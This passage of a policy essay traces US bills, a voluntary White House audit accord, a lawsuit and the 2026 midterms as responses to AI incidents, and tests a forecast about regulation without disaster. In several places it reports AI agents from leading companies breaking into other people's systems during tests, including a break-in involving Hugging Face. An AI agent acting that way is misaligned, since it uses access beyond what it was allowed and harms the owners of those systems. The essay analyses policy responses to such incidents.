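Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the oversight of frontier developers. Despite the timing, the bill was mostly not a response to the break-in. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as part of the Great American AI Act, and the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* dates the draft of that act to seven weeks earlier. The news may have affected when the bill was introduced, but it had little effect on the text.

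Other bills responded to the incidents more directly. In July Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models it judged too dangerous. On 3 September Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would give the government's standards institute a year to write security standards for organisations that use AI agents, covering, for example, tamper-proof records of what the agents do. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them (Sabin 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). The same week, American officials urged other G20 governments to take a hands-off approach to AI.

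Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in the second week of September. He accused the company of withholding important details and asked for internal documents by 1 October. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) notes that he also quoted warnings from two Anthropic researchers to support his inquiry. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in public, said that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague, replied that he put the chance within ten years above 10 per cent. The break-in, which was a near-miss, and the warnings, which were close to an exposé, came within weeks of each other.

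Hawley and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senator John Kennedy was preparing a bill on an AI "kill switch", and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators expected none of these to move soon (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by the campaign group ARI (2026), a coalition argued that the summer's incidents called for mandatory government standards and that voluntary transparency would keep falling short. The next day, Saxena reported that none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

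On 29 September the administration offered its alternative, a commitment to independent audits, stronger internal controls and review by a committee of each company's board. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it after meeting Trump, who called it "morally binding". Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it and described it as a stopgap while Trump opposes federal legislation.

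That same day, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court over the break-in. The group asked for an order keeping the company and its agents out of other people's computers, but did not seek damages. OpenAI said the suit had no merit. A ruling against the company could restrict it more than any law Congress has passed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend the Senate hearing on 30 September. Hawley argued that a company whose AI causes damage should pay for it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, thought existing laws might already apply to OpenAI, but he considered criminal laws that require proof of a person's intent poorly suited to autonomous systems. He urged senators to consider liability without proof of fault when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

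The main objection at the hearing concerned China. Senator Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that controls the internet so tightly would let AI agents operate unchecked. The exchange bears on Krueger's comparison with nuclear weapons because some senators who took the danger seriously still regarded a rival's progress as a reason not to slow down.

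### Audits by New Year, and three stronger bills

The White House later set deadlines for its accord. By 31 December 2026, the six signatories are to hire an outside auditor, form a team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

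By 4 December there were also three serious federal proposals, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Unlike the June draft, none would override stronger state laws.

- The revised FRONTIER Act, now Trahan's alone, prescribes least and sets no binding federal safety standards.
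- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, somewhat as the FDA approves drugs.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others. The regulator could also limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow for AI. They also write that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, companies may feel less free to refuse a "voluntary" review than the June order suggests, but a company that refused would not be breaking any rule.

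### Companies that slow themselves

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

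American nuclear companies began to police one another after Three Mile Island, at a time when their regulator was withholding licences. AI companies face no regulator that withholds licences, and, as Russell warned, a company that slows down alone mostly gives its rivals time to gain ground.

Companies that support regulation don't necessarily support strong regulation. In October, *Politico* published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and feared that it could close a policy window that seemed wide open. The three December bills suggest that the window hasn't closed yet.

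### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In Kingdon's model, this would be a change in the politics stream, and it happened without a disaster.

How much AI affected the vote is disputed. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026), who directs the Higher Ground Institute, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that he thinks AI decided few votes outside some local contests. Both can be right, since people may care about an issue without it changing their vote. The poll question also combined AI with data centres, which many voters dislike for reasons unrelated to dangerous models, such as higher electricity bills.

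Hashim expects a bill with tough standards and mandatory testing to pass in the first months of 2027. On his early count, Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and up to 261 in the House, so they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. But Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump could still veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which on the same count would require at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump might sign the bill, partly because the companies are toning down their opposition.

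Technology journalist Casey Newton is warier. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises his comparison of AI with social media, for which Congress never passed meaningful rules despite years of anger after the 2016 election. Judges and juries have done most of the regulating instead.

### Has the forecast failed?

| Measure | What came before it | Was a proposal waiting? | Effect by December 2026 |
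|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No disaster | Yes | Founded, with power to withdraw models |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, 2025 | No disaster | Yes, stricter ones | Founded duties to disclose |
| State chatbot laws, 2025 | Deaths of minors | No | Founded |
| Take It Down Act, 2025 | Fake images of teenagers | Yes | Tightened |
| EU nudification ban, 2026 | Grok scandal | No, but an amendment was pending | Tightened |
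| June order, 2026 | Announcement of Mythos | No | Voluntary reviews |
| White House accord, 2026 | Break-ins during tests | Partly | Voluntary audits |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI | Mythos, break-ins, elections | Partly | None, not law |

Some of this evidence still supports the view of the executive who spoke to Russell. California and New York can make a developer publish its plans, but neither can keep a dangerous model off the market, and no federal agency has clear legal power to do so. When AI agents from the leading companies broke into other people's systems, the government asked those companies to hire auditors. Only the EU has gone further without a disaster, but it has postponed part of its law.

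Krueger's side can answer that 2026 is too early to judge. The three December bills came less than five months after OpenAI's disclosure. Congress took longer than that to act after the elixir poisonings and the *Exxon Valdez*, and for AI it would also have to create a regulator. Between April and December, federal politicians went from trying to override state laws to drafting a licensing system, without an AI disaster having happened.

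The second reading seems somewhat better supported, mainly because of the EU. For the United States, the next year or two should provide more evidence than the last five. If Congress passes binding limits in 2027 without a disaster first, the executive will have been wrong about the country where most of the leading companies are based. He will look right if the bills stall or are cut back to disclosure requirements while break-ins continue and the public gets used to them. A veto would be harder to interpret, because it would reflect one president's wishes and give little evidence of whether legislatures can act on warnings.

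A disaster before the vote, such as the blackout Hinton expects by the end of 2027, would prevent a clear test of whether Congress will act without one. If a law followed within weeks, many people would credit the disaster, as they credited the *Moselle* explosion. The bills of December 2026 would then be the best evidence of how much Congress had been ready to do without the disaster.
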